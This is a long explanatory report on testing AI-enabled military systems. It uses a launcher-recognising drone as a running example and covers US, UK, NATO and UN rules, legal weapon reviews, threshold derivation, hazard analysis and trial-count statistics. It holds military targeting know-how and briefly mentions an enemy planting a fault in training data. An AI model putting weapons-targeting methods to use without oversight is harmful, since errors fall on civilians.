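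| Decision rule | Criteria linked to each decision | The rule itself |

The manuals are firmest about independence. A contractor could not satisfy them with test images that its own engineers had chosen and already used.

The US rules are weaker on statistics. The planning manual's section on test events calls for each strategy to describe its sample size and, "where appropriate", measures such as power and confidence. Power is the chance of passing a good system. A programme could comply with the manual by choosing much lower figures than the drone test's 90% confidence and 93% power, or by arguing that such measures were inappropriate for its test.

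The AI manual likewise has test organisations define criteria for an adequate test. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they resemble the operating environment, but it sets no minimum for either.

The absence of numbers is partly unavoidable because the manuals, like NIST's framework, cover too many kinds of system for one figure to suit them all. Their advantage over the framework is that they require a programme to commit itself in writing before the operational test and to get that commitment approved. A developer who filmed only five launchers on a clear afternoon would at least have to justify the sample size.

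### Has the AI manual changed since 2024?

The AI manual appears to be in force in its original form. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list, dates both manuals 9 December 2024 and shows no changes to either. Its newest entry is dated 10 July 2026, so the list does not rule out a later amendment. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) joined the series in February, but it covers developmental testing of cybersecurity and does not replace the AI manual.

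In March 2026 the department was planning to revise its policies on weapon testing in response to a GAO recommendation that developmental and operational testers have a say in acquisition strategies. That change would involve testers earlier, but it would not by itself extend the AI manual to generative AI or add any thresholds.

In January 2026, a new joint requirements process replaced the one that had supplied the performance requirements, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff. The planning manual still refers to the old process.

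The 2024 rules also do not cover every system in use. DOT&E says it is phasing them in, and that they apply to new programmes and to existing ones when they update their test strategies. A recogniser whose strategy dates from 2023 could therefore remain under the older rules for years. However, DOT&E says it may keep AI-enabled programmes on the oversight list for longer, until the new test process is proven.

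### Additional rules for autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Its strictest rules concern weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not cover the unarmed drone, but the strictest rules would apply if the Army armed it with a missile and let it attack launchers without an operator's approval.

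The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The Army would have to show that the people who launched the armed drone understood what it might attack and could set suitable limits.

Its testing standard is more specific than the general rules. Realistic developmental and operational tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get operator input before continuing. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended attack.

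For the armed drone, testers would need to do more than measure recall. They might have a launcher drive out of the permitted area during an attack, to see whether the drone stopped. They might also jam the link when the drone should ask for instructions. If the Army later changed the software, testers would have to check that the safety features still worked. The directive also calls for new tests when machine learning changes how the system operates.

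Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the proposal. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the reviewers check the test evidence, the safeguards, the operators' training and the legal review.

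Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including certain human-supervised defences that protect bases and crewed ships from incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The directive uses the word "minimise" but still does not specify how many unintended attacks in 10,000 would be too many, so the decision falls to the programme and then to three senior officials. A small programme would otherwise receive less scrutiny. In August 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023, without changes.

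### Guidance that programmes may ignore

In 2024 the CDAO supplemented these rules with a Test and Evaluation Strategy Framework and more detailed guidance on testing AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes these documents as advice on metrics for AI, performance criteria for systems whose outputs vary, and finding the operating envelope. They would help a team fill in the right-hand column of the table above, but the team does not have to follow them.

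The two developmental testing guidebooks of 2025, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems, are also advisory. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats testing as a source of information for designers and for the people who plan how troops will use the system. It recommends early work on emergent behaviour, human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (operators relying on a system only as far as its performance justifies). Faults in these areas, it argues, lead to costly rework if found late.

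Engineers can fix a recogniser most cheaply during developmental testing, yet the AI manual is binding only for operational and live-fire testing. DOT&E says it also writes guidebooks to accompany the manuals, partly because offices can revise advice more quickly than binding rules. It chose manuals for the main requirements because they carry more authority, outlast changes of leadership and make it easier to hold people accountable.

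### A study of the software pathway

Lugo, who has worked in defence acquisition, and Davis, a software engineering researcher, studied whether a programme office could use this mixture of rules and advice to plan an AI purchase. They examined the documents related to the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software.

They invented two programmes. One was a targeting aid that combined optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It ran on equipment near the front with unreliable communications. The other was a conventional flight planner that calculated fuel-efficient routes. Because both programmes followed the same pathway, they could attribute a difficulty to AI if it affected only the targeting aid, and to a general weakness if it affected both.

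The researchers took each programme through five planning episodes and checked the official documents for guidance on the decisions that arose. They rated the guidance explicit if it contained a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement, partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was nothing meaningful. For the flight planner, the core guidance was generally sufficient. For the targeting aid, only the guidance on testing was rated explicit.

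| Concern | Rating | What Lugo and Davis found lacking | Related requirement in the AI manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Minimum content on the origin, labelling and versions of data | Data cards, and access to training data |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific criteria in the core testing instructions | Model metrics and independent test data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and software | A record of data and model versions |
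| Management after fielding | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining and limits on drift | Criteria for new tests, and timely detection of drift |
| Human oversight | Partial | Review points and standard decision criteria | A strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming |

Testing was covered explicitly only because the researchers counted the CDAO's supplementary guidance. The core instructions required a test strategy but included little on how to judge a system whose performance varies with conditions. An office that overlooked the CDAO documents might test the targeting aid as if it were the flight planner, using fixed inputs and expected outputs. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the standard planning documents to include the AI requirements where staff will use them.

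The ratings warrant some caution because the programmes were imaginary and the study covered only the planning phase. One author made all the primary judgements, so there is no measure of whether another expert would agree. An explicit rating does not mean that the guidance contained a threshold.

A larger problem is that the study's November 2025 list of documents omits the AI manual. For testing, the list relies on a 2020 instruction, but the December 2024 rules had already replaced that instruction's provisions on operational and live-fire tests. The AI manual applies to the software pathway and addresses all five concerns to some extent, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The finding that AI-specific expectations come from supplementary guidance is therefore too strong for operational testing. It is more convincing for developmental testing, where the detailed advice on AI is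 still in guidebooks.

The omission may support the researchers' complaint that the requirements are too scattered. They searched the policy collection of the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), among other sources. DAU's change log lists the December 2024 general testing instruction and the February 2025 guidebook, but not the AI manual.

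## What do other countries, NATO and the law of war require?

British rules, like the Pentagon's, require each project to set performance targets and test against them, but do not specify the figures. NATO's principles and the international proposals are even less specific. A reviewer applying the law of war must also determine whether armed forces could use a weapon lawfully, and needs more than an overall score to do so.

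### The UK directive on dependable AI

The main British rule is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It covers nearly all defence projects that include AI, with exceptions such as predictive text and low-risk office tools. Its scope is wider than the US AI manual's because it includes reinforcement learning and large language models as well as recognisers like the drone's.

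Some of its duties fall on organisations. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding bodies must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have suitable assurance. Each body's board must also send a senior official an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry has appointed its officer. These duties resemble NIST's Govern function, and an organisation could fulfil them without flight-testing a drone.

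Other duties fall on each project. The drone's project team would have to:

- define the operating envelope, which JSP 936 calls the operational design domain
- set performance targets for that envelope, and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure
- keep separate training, test and verification data
- test across the whole envelope, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and show that the AI behaves safely outside it
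- analyse any differences between the test environment and the system in the field
- check old behaviours as well as new ones after an update
- monitor the system's performance and surroundings in use.

The team sets its own targets. JSP 936 has no scale of dependability and leaves the risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate. It does rate ethical risk, from minor to critical, but that rating determines how senior an official must approve the project, not how much test data the testers must collect.

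One provision could help a team find a threshold. If AI replaces or supplements an existing method, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the AI is "globally at least equivalent". For example, if analysts find 70% of launchers from the video alone, the recogniser would have to find at least 70%, which testers can measure. But an overall comparison can hide a change in the kind of errors. A recogniser that found 95% of launchers in the desert and 45% in the snow would match analysts who found 70% in both, if the test included equal numbers of launchers in each setting.

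JSP 936 is weaker than the US manual on independent data. A separate team uses the verification data to check the model, but the project only has to collect those data separately "where possible", and may split a single dataset into three. A British team could therefore end up verifying the recogniser with more of the developer's summer desert images, and would then struggle to show that it had tested across an envelope that included snow.

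The ministry describes the directive as in many respects an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A project that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply later. But the directive prohibits a project from adopting AI if vague requirements or unpredictable behaviour make the assurance too uncertain.

The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a pilot platform on which suppliers can test their models against defence tasks. The platform could help the ministry reject a poor recogniser before buying it, but testing the model alone would not cover the drone's camera, radio link or analyst.

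### Britain's plans for testing

The UK Ministry of Defence's January 2026 guidance on test and evaluation covers all military equipment and sets no criteria for AI. The guidance is a plan rather than a rule, and the ministry offers its initiatives "without prejudice or commitment" on the web page that introduces it, *Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE)* (2024).

The guidance is most useful where it frankly explains what Britain cannot test. The ministry considers it neither practical nor affordable to run realistic live tests of increasingly capable and interconnected systems within the UK. Satellites can observe outdoor trials, and British ranges cannot easily reproduce wartime jamming and radio traffic. The ministry therefore wants to combine simulation, range tests and data from exercises and operations. It also wants testing to continue throughout a system's life, since some software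 may need updates within hours.

This need not excuse the drone's team from field trials, because a few trucks and nets at a range are cheap. It is a greater problem for a network of drones, radars and missile batteries. JSP 936 also requires tests across the network's whole envelope, and much of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

### NATO, Australia and the EU

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. As Callahan summarises it, the strategy has six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It also aims for all AI systems to follow a verifiable framework of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. None of the principles contains a measure or a threshold. When Britain issued JSP 936, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing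 a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard would help testers more if it certified individual systems rather than how an organisation manages them, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

Australia gave some of its views at UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held in Geneva by a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the group's final session, the Australian delegate supported "realistic" simulations, which give users confidence in a system and inform their judgement. The delegate also wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable" and "explainable". France had made a similar proposal, and Singapore supported both countries.

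The qualifier is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but someone still has to decide how much predictability is adequate. Singapore's delegate said that the United Arab Emirates and others had kept asking what standard the text required. Australia's statement gives no figure for predictability or any other property of a single system.

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk civilian systems, including on data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 2(3) excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company is responsible for it. If a European army bought the drone for military use only, the Act would not apply, and national rules would determine how testers examined it. If the maker also sold the recogniser to a civilian police force, the Act could cover the police version. Even then,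 the Act requires only that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so it would not give testers a pass mark.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers normally consider the use the state expects, not every conceivable misuse. The article prescribes no test or standard of evidence, and states do not have to publish their reviews.

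The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its policy has long required legal reviews, including under Directive 3000.09. Ukraine's delegate in Geneva observed that some other states outside the Protocol also have effective review procedures, and that some members have none.

If the Army armed the drone and let it attack launchers without an operator's approval, it would clearly need a review. It is less clear whether the unarmed drone would need one. In September 2026 the UN experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find and attack a target without human intervention. Earlier drafts had referred to a "functionally integrated" combination. The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could include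 sensors that only might contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36.

On Sari's reading, the unarmed drone could become part of an autonomous weapon if the Army connected it directly to a missile battery that fired at whatever the recogniser marked. Sari adds that the mix of sensors and weapons in a network may change from one attack to the next, so a tester might not know in advance exactly what to test. The group's chair, however, maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

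### What a legal reviewer needs from testers

Suppose the developer of the armed drone tells a legal reviewer that its recogniser is 97% accurate. That figure came from an area where 50 vehicles in 1,000 were launchers. In an area where only 5 in 1,000 are, accuracy rises to 98% but precision drops from 67% to 16%, as it did for the unarmed drone. If the drone met vehicles in random order and attacked the first one it marked, about one attack in three in the first area, and about five in six in the second, would hit something other than a launcher. A reviewer who has to consider particular circumstances of use could therefore reach different conclusions about the same software for the two areas.

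The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, so the reviewer also needs to know which vehicles the software marks by mistake. In the first area, the software wrongly marks 20 vehicles, which might be 18 of the 60 fuel tankers and 2 of the other 890 vehicles. The false-positive rate would then be about 2% overall but 30% for tankers. This would be a serious legal problem if the tankers were civilian, whereas if all 20 mistakes were enemy army trucks, the attacks might waste missiles but be lawful. Accuracy would be the same in both cases. A missed launcher also lowers accuracy, although a miss does not breach the rule on distinction.

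Some targets are much harder to test for than launchers. In Callahan's example of identical pickup trucks, a truck's status depends on who is using it and for what, which a camera may not reveal. A launcher is a military objective by its nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a binding treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to such objectives and to prohibit systems that target people directly. Restricting the objectives would also make testing easier, since the software would have to recognise what an object is, not how people are using it.

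Under the proportionality rule, an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Testers cannot make that comparison for a commander, but they can measure much of what goes into it. For the armed drone, they could measure how far the missile lands from its aim point, how widely its fragments spread, and whether the drone detects a bus that arrives after it has selected a target.

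Callahan proposes using simulated scenarios to test generative AI that recommends strikes. In one, an AI system recommends a strike on a command post near a school or clinic. Testers would check whether it suggests a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a non-violent method, and whether it advises against a strike that would cause excessive harm. This is a promising way to expose bad advice in clear cases, but it is less convincing for close ones, where experienced lawyers may disagree about the right answer and any score would partly depend on whom the testers asked.

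Predictability is not a separate principle in the way that distinction and proportionality are, but attackers need it to comply with both. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A reviewer of the armed drone would want to know:

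- where in the operating envelope its performance starts to fail
- how much its behaviour varies when testers repeat the same scenario
- what it does in fog, under jamming or among vehicles it has never seen
- whether it obeys limits on time and area, and stops when an operator tells it to.

Limits make the effects easier to predict. The expert group's draft lists limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, and JSP 936 notes that such limits help a team quantify the risk. For example, a drone with one missile can make at most one wrongful attack per flight, although that attack could still hit a bus.

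The law sets no acceptable error rate, so the reviewer has to use judgement. The reviewer may approve the drone only for certain conditions, such as daylight use in areas without civilian traffic. Testers would then have to show that the drone performs well enough under those conditions, and commanders would have to keep to them.

### International proposals

The most detailed international list of testing practices came from unofficial, or "track 2", talks between academics. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, summarises a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts worked on for nearly two years in these talks. Their agreement shows that experts from rival powers can accept common testing principles, but it does not bind their governments.

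Of the 22 practices, 15 concern the testing itself and the other seven are mainly for governments. The experts want systems tested as a whole as well as in parts, in conditions as close as possible to those expected in operations. Plans should identify possible catastrophic errors and explain how testers will validate simulations, especially where an enemy is likely to deceive the AI. Testing should also produce the evidence needed for legal reviews. The experts call for clear performance indicators but do not specify them, so the drone's team would still have to choose its own measures and thresholds.

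The REAIM Blueprint for Action has more official support but less detail. About 60 countries endorsed it at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024, though China did not. The Blueprint is not legally binding. It commits its supporters to further discussion of measures such as rigorous testing and evaluation protocols, but does not set out a protocol itself.

The UN talks could eventually produce something stronger. Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" test and evaluate autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of operational use, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets. At the experts' final session, Ukraine's delegate argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The British delegate preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence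 might show how a weapon would perform. Britain's position makes sense for a drone that testers can fly at a range, but Ukraine's is stronger for attacks that they cannot stage safely.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the convention agreed to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant to accept one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the decision fell short of a mandate for a treaty. If the drafters keep the experts' wording on testing, the instrument would call for states to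 test their weapons in realistic conditions, but each state would still decide how many trials to run and what result to accept.

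## How is a mission turned into requirements that can be tested?

Neither the rules nor the law supplies thresholds, so each programme has to derive its own from its mission. For the drone, the programme has to work out why the recogniser should find at least 80% of launchers and mark at most 3% of other objects, and why a box should reach the screen within 10 seconds.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) describes test design as four steps: identifying the system's tasks, measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a set of test points that lets testers draw conclusions across those conditions. It argues that AI does not change these steps but makes the usual techniques for carrying them out less effective. A written requirement also needs a threshold and a link to a decision.

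### From the mission task to a written requirement

Suppose an Army unit with a drone must find mobile launchers in its sector and report them before they move. Its commander needs the unit to report at least 70% of the launchers the drone flies past, at any hour of a shift.

Testers turn the task into a question that the test must answer, which US testers call a critical operational issue. *Critical Operational Issues*, a page on the unofficial reference site AcqNotes, defines it as an issue of effectiveness or suitability rather than a parameter or threshold. For the drone, the question is whether ordinary analysts using the recogniser can find and report launchers in time.

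Testers cannot measure "in time" directly, so they measure how many launchers and other objects the software marks, how long each box takes to appear, and how many of the correct boxes analysts confirm. The thresholds follow from facts about the mission, which are invented for this example.

| Threshold | Facts about the mission | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 80% | The unit must report 70% of launchers, and analysts confirm 90% of those the software marks | 70% ÷ 90% = 78%, rounded up |
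| False-positive rate of at most 3% | The drone passes 400 vehicles an hour, and an analyst can dismiss 12 false alarms an hour without neglecting the video | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% |
| Delay of at most 10 seconds | A vehicle stays in view for 30 seconds, and an analyst needs 20 to judge it | 30 − 20 = 10 seconds |

The recall calculation assumes that analysts never spot a launcher the software has missed, so it errs on the side of caution. With the test conditions and the decision added, the requirement reads:

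> Within the operating envelope, model version 4.2 on the production drone shall place a box on the analyst's screen within 10 seconds for at least 80% of launchers, and for at most 3% of other vehicles and decoys. Testers shall demonstrate each rate with 90% confidence, using 100 sightings of launchers and 1,000 of other vehicles and decoys. They shall stage these sightings themselves and withhold them from the developer. The model passes if it marks at least 86 of the launchers and at most 22 of the other objects. The milestone decision authority shall receive the result before deciding on full production.

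The commander requires only that the unit report 70% of launchers. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense treats the use of AI as a design choice that should not itself be a capability requirement. A new radar that let the unit report 70% of launchers without AI would also meet the commander's requirement. The 80% is a derived requirement, which applies only to this design and to analysts who confirm nine in ten correct boxes.

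### The operating envelope

The requirement means little until someone defines the envelope. Here is one possible version.

| Condition | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert and snow | Forest and towns |
| Light and weather | Day and dusk, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres | Night, fog and heavy snowfall |
| Range | 1,000 to 3,000 metres | Nearer or farther |
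| Sensor state | Clean, focused lens, with no gap in the video longer than 2 seconds | Dirty or cracked lens, or longer gaps |
| Camouflage | None, or nets of known types | New nets, or a launcher disguised as a lorry |
| Enemy behaviour | Inflatable decoys and intermittent jamming | Paint designed to fool the model, or continuous jamming |

*Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues, 2024) recommends recording such limits in the system's engineering diagrams. Testers can then compare the conditions the system will meet with the data it was trained on. For the drone, they would see that the envelope includes snow, which is missing from the developer's summer images.

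A second requirement might state that, within 5 seconds of the drone crossing a limit, the screen shall show a warning and hide the confidence scores but keep showing the video, so that the analyst can search unaided. Testers would check this by flying across each limit in both directions. They would also measure recall just inside the limits, because a good overall average could hide poor recall there.

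The drone can check its position, the light, the range and the sharpness of its picture. It probably cannot detect that the enemy has begun to use a new kind of net, so the unit would have to learn this from intelligence or from launchers the drone has missed. If people have to watch for the drone's operating limits, the Department of Defense advises measuring how quickly the information reaches them and whether they stay effective when they are overworked, tired or bored.

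A developer whose recogniser fails in snow has an interest in removing snow from the operating envelope. That may be a legitimate solution, but the unit then gets a system that isn't required to work in snow, so the commander should have to agree to the change.

### Where to spend the testing effort

Even this small envelope contains more combinations of conditions than a programme can test in flight. Planners can use hazard analysis to find how a system could contribute to harm, and mission-based risk assessment to find how an enemy or the surroundings could make the mission fail.

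In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends a form of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can reveal dangers that arise even when every component works as designed. It has four steps, applied here to the drone.

1. The analysts of the hazard name the losses they want to prevent, such as a strike on civilians, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as a report of a launcher where there is none.
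2. They draw the control structure, showing who directs what and what information comes back. The commander directs the analyst and the analyst directs the drone, which returns video and boxes.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. Someone may fail to act, act when they should not, act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continue for too long or too short a time. Reporting a launcher after it has driven away is an action that comes too late.
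4. They work out how each unsafe action could happen. If the radio link freezes, for instance, an old box may stay on the screen while a fuel tanker parks where the launcher stood.

The fourth step produces a test that nobody would derive from a recall figure, in which testers interrupt the link, swap the vehicles and see what the analyst reports.

The department describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team applied STPA after the aircraft had completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before it flew. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and machine, and these led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that the standard reviews had missed a lot, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

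STPA does not estimate how likely or severe a loss is, and the quality of its results depends on the experts who take part. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes combining it with traditional risk assessment, as an alternative to the grid the US military normally uses to rank hazards. Generating a sufficiently complete set of hazards is also difficult, as the team in *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study* (2025) found when it tested a language model that retrieves documents before it answers. The team wrote a reusable set of critical scenarios, such as users relying on the system too much or too little, and adapted them to the system under test.

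The Department of Defense manual *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires mission-based risk assessment. *Mission Based Risk Assessment*, a presentation by Brunton and Saunders for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, describes a version derived from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Planners define the mission and its unacceptable losses, model how the system works, trace possible attack paths, try these in wargames or simulations, and rank the scenarios for testing.

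Brunton and Saunders's main example is an aircraft facing three threats that each pose a low risk alone. An energy weapon warms a patch of its skin, a heat-seeking missile would normally fail to lock on, and a cyber or electronic attack delays its internal communications by a second. When the three are combined, the hot patch guides the missile and the delay lets it get closer, so the aircraft may be lost. They add that a lack of intelligence about such a plan does not remove the risk.

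The same could happen to the drone. Suppose a box normally appears after 5 seconds and the analyst decides 20 seconds later, which leaves 5 seconds before the launcher passes out of view. Nets, jamming and a nearby decoy might each add 3 seconds. Any one of them would still leave the analyst enough time, but all three would bring the total to 34 seconds, too late to catch the launcher. Planners who saw this would assign fewer flights to each threat alone and more to the three together.

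### Why rare targets change the result

Launchers are rare, which affects the choice of measures and test data. Suppose a recogniser has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, both better than required. The table compares its results in the field with those on a test set that is half launchers.

| | Field: 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Test set: 5,000 launchers among 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
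| Launchers marked | 95 | 4,750 |
| Other vehicles marked | 198 | 100 |
| Precision | 95 ÷ 293 = 32% | 4,750 ÷ 4,850 = 98% |

The model is the same in both columns. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, then:

precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is 1%, precision depends mainly on how the system classifies the 9,900 other vehicles. Even perfect recall would raise precision only to 34%. To reach 50%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to just under 1%. A developer who advertised 98% precision would be reporting a true result, but the unit could learn almost nothing from it about what to expect in daily use.

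Testers should use a test set with a much higher share of launchers than the field has, because copying the field's mix of vehicles would mean filming 10,000 of them to see 100 launchers. The Department of Defense likewise warns that representative data are not sufficient, and may be counterproductive, for missions that depend on very rare events. Testers can measure recall and the false-positive rate on the set with extra launchers, then use the formula to calculate precision for the mix they expect in the field. The planning manual refers to a mission profile, which gives the expected frequency of each type of operation. Testers can use it as a starting point for estimating that mix.

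This works only if the other vehicles in the test resemble those in the field. If fuel tankers cause most of the false alarms, as in the armed drone example, an area with twice the share of tankers would raise the false alarm rate from about 2% to about 4%, and the recogniser would exceed its 3% limit without any change to the software. Testers should therefore report the false alarm rate for each type of vehicle.

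Combined scores can also mislead. The F1 score merges precision and recall into one number and gives them equal weight. The recogniser in the table scores 0.48 in the field. A recogniser with the precision and recall figures swapped would get the same score, but it would raise hardly any false alarms and miss two launchers in three. The department points out that commanders usually prefer one such model to the other.

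### Who decides how many errors are acceptable?

Formally, the user does, and DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes a test plan that takes its thresholds from the programme's capability documents.

The threshold is hard to set because the unit benefits from every launcher it finds, while a false report may harm civilians. Testers can at least express the threshold in terms of its consequences, which a commander and a military lawyer can debate more usefully than a 3% limit. That limit allows 12 false alarms an hour. If analysts wrongly approve one in 200 of them, the unit will send a false report about once every 17 hours of flying.

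The Pentagon has given conflicting advice on using human performance as a standard. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense called human baselines "ill-defined" and warned against requirements such as detecting targets as well as humans do, because they do not specify whether the comparison is with the best person or the average one. In September, the office that issued the guidebook recommended human proficiency standards as baselines for autonomous systems, but conceded that suitable standards may not exist.

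The earlier warning is the stronger one for the drone. An analyst might find 70% of launchers when fresh and 50% after eight hours, so "as good as an analyst" could mean either. Matching a person may also be too low a standard, because a software fault affects every drone that carries the software, while an analyst's blind spot affects only one screen. It may be too high a standard for a unit that has nobody to watch the video. The best use of a baseline is probably to measure analysts on the same footage, at a stated point in their shift, and let the commander choose the required figure after seeing the result.

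### Requirements that come too early or remain vague

Officials often have to write requirements before anyone knows what a model can do or what it will encounter. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool. Engineers who lack experience of autonomy may require the arm both to touch no objects and to grasp the tool. Or they may delete every detailed requirement as untestable, which leaves the designer with no guidance. The drone's requirements would conflict in a similar way if they forbade it to mark civilian lorries but required it to mark launchers disguised as them.

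The department advises specifying what the system must achieve rather than how, asking for the minimum capability needed, and writing down the assumptions. Writing down the assumptions matters most for the drone, because its 80% figure depends on the assumption that analysts confirm 90% of correct boxes.

Qualities such as "trustworthy" are harder to turn into testable requirements. The Department of Defense admits that measures for its own ethical principles "are not well established". An older National Academies study tentatively concluded that situation awareness has too many dimensions for any single measure to capture its value. The drone's testers could divide trustworthiness into parts: whether recall holds steady across repeated flights, whether the warning appears at the edge of the envelope, and whether analysts accept correct boxes and reject wrong ones. But a recogniser could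 do well on all of these and still contain a fault that an enemy had planted in its training data, so a requirement should not imply that a test can establish trustworthiness.

### Fixing thresholds early or revising them

Thresholds should be fixed early, mainly to stop people from adjusting them to fit the test results. If the recogniser finds 77% of launchers and the schedule is tight, a manager will be tempted to decide that 75% is enough. Early goals also let testers plot failures over time and see whether the system is on course to meet them, which is why the Department of Defense recommends them. And a company cannot sensibly bid for a contract without knowing the threshold its system must meet.

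Early thresholds rest on guesses, so they may need revision. CNAS (2025) recommends revising metrics as development proceeds, because technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. The Department of Defense expects programmes to accept a shortfall on one measure if a better result on another preserves the mission. Suppose the recogniser finds only 77% of launchers but shows each box within 4 seconds, and analysts use the extra time to confirm 95% of the launchers it finds. The unit would then report 73% of all launchers, which is more than the commander asked for.

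Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different figures. The 70% is what the unit needs, and only the commander should be able to change it. The 80% is an engineering estimate, and the programme should revise it when trials show that analysts do better or worse than expected. To keep the revision honest, the programme should record its reasons and set the new figure before the next test, which should use new footage.

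A programme can also keep the threshold and give the system a smaller task. Porter and colleagues compare this to training junior doctors. The military would first field a system's least risky capability under supervision, and gather evidence on the riskier ones before allowing them. The drone might start by flying over empty desert, with an analyst watching all the video.

Thresholds for attacks will need the most revision. Porter and colleagues suggest that testers compare how quickly an enemy can find new ways to exploit the system with how quickly its developers can respond, rather than test only against a fixed list of attacks. If the enemy can produce a new decoy every three months and the developer needs five months to retrain the model, the recogniser will be vulnerable to the newest decoys for much of its service life, even if it passed every test on the original list.

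## How many trials are needed, and under which conditions?

The drone's requirement calls for only 100 sightings of launchers because its threshold, 80%, is modest. Suppose the Army arms the drone and wants evidence that at least 99% of its attacks stay within the commander's limits on time and area. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of *n* attacks in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. Testers want that chance to be at most 5%, so that a worse drone would rarely produce a perfect record by luck:

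0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure to show at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence. If they want to allow one failure, they must add the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, which first holds at *n* = 473

The longer test is less likely to reject a good system. A drone with a true reliability of 99.9% would pass the 299-trial test about 74% of the time and the 473-trial test about 92% of the time.

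Both numbers depend on three assumptions:

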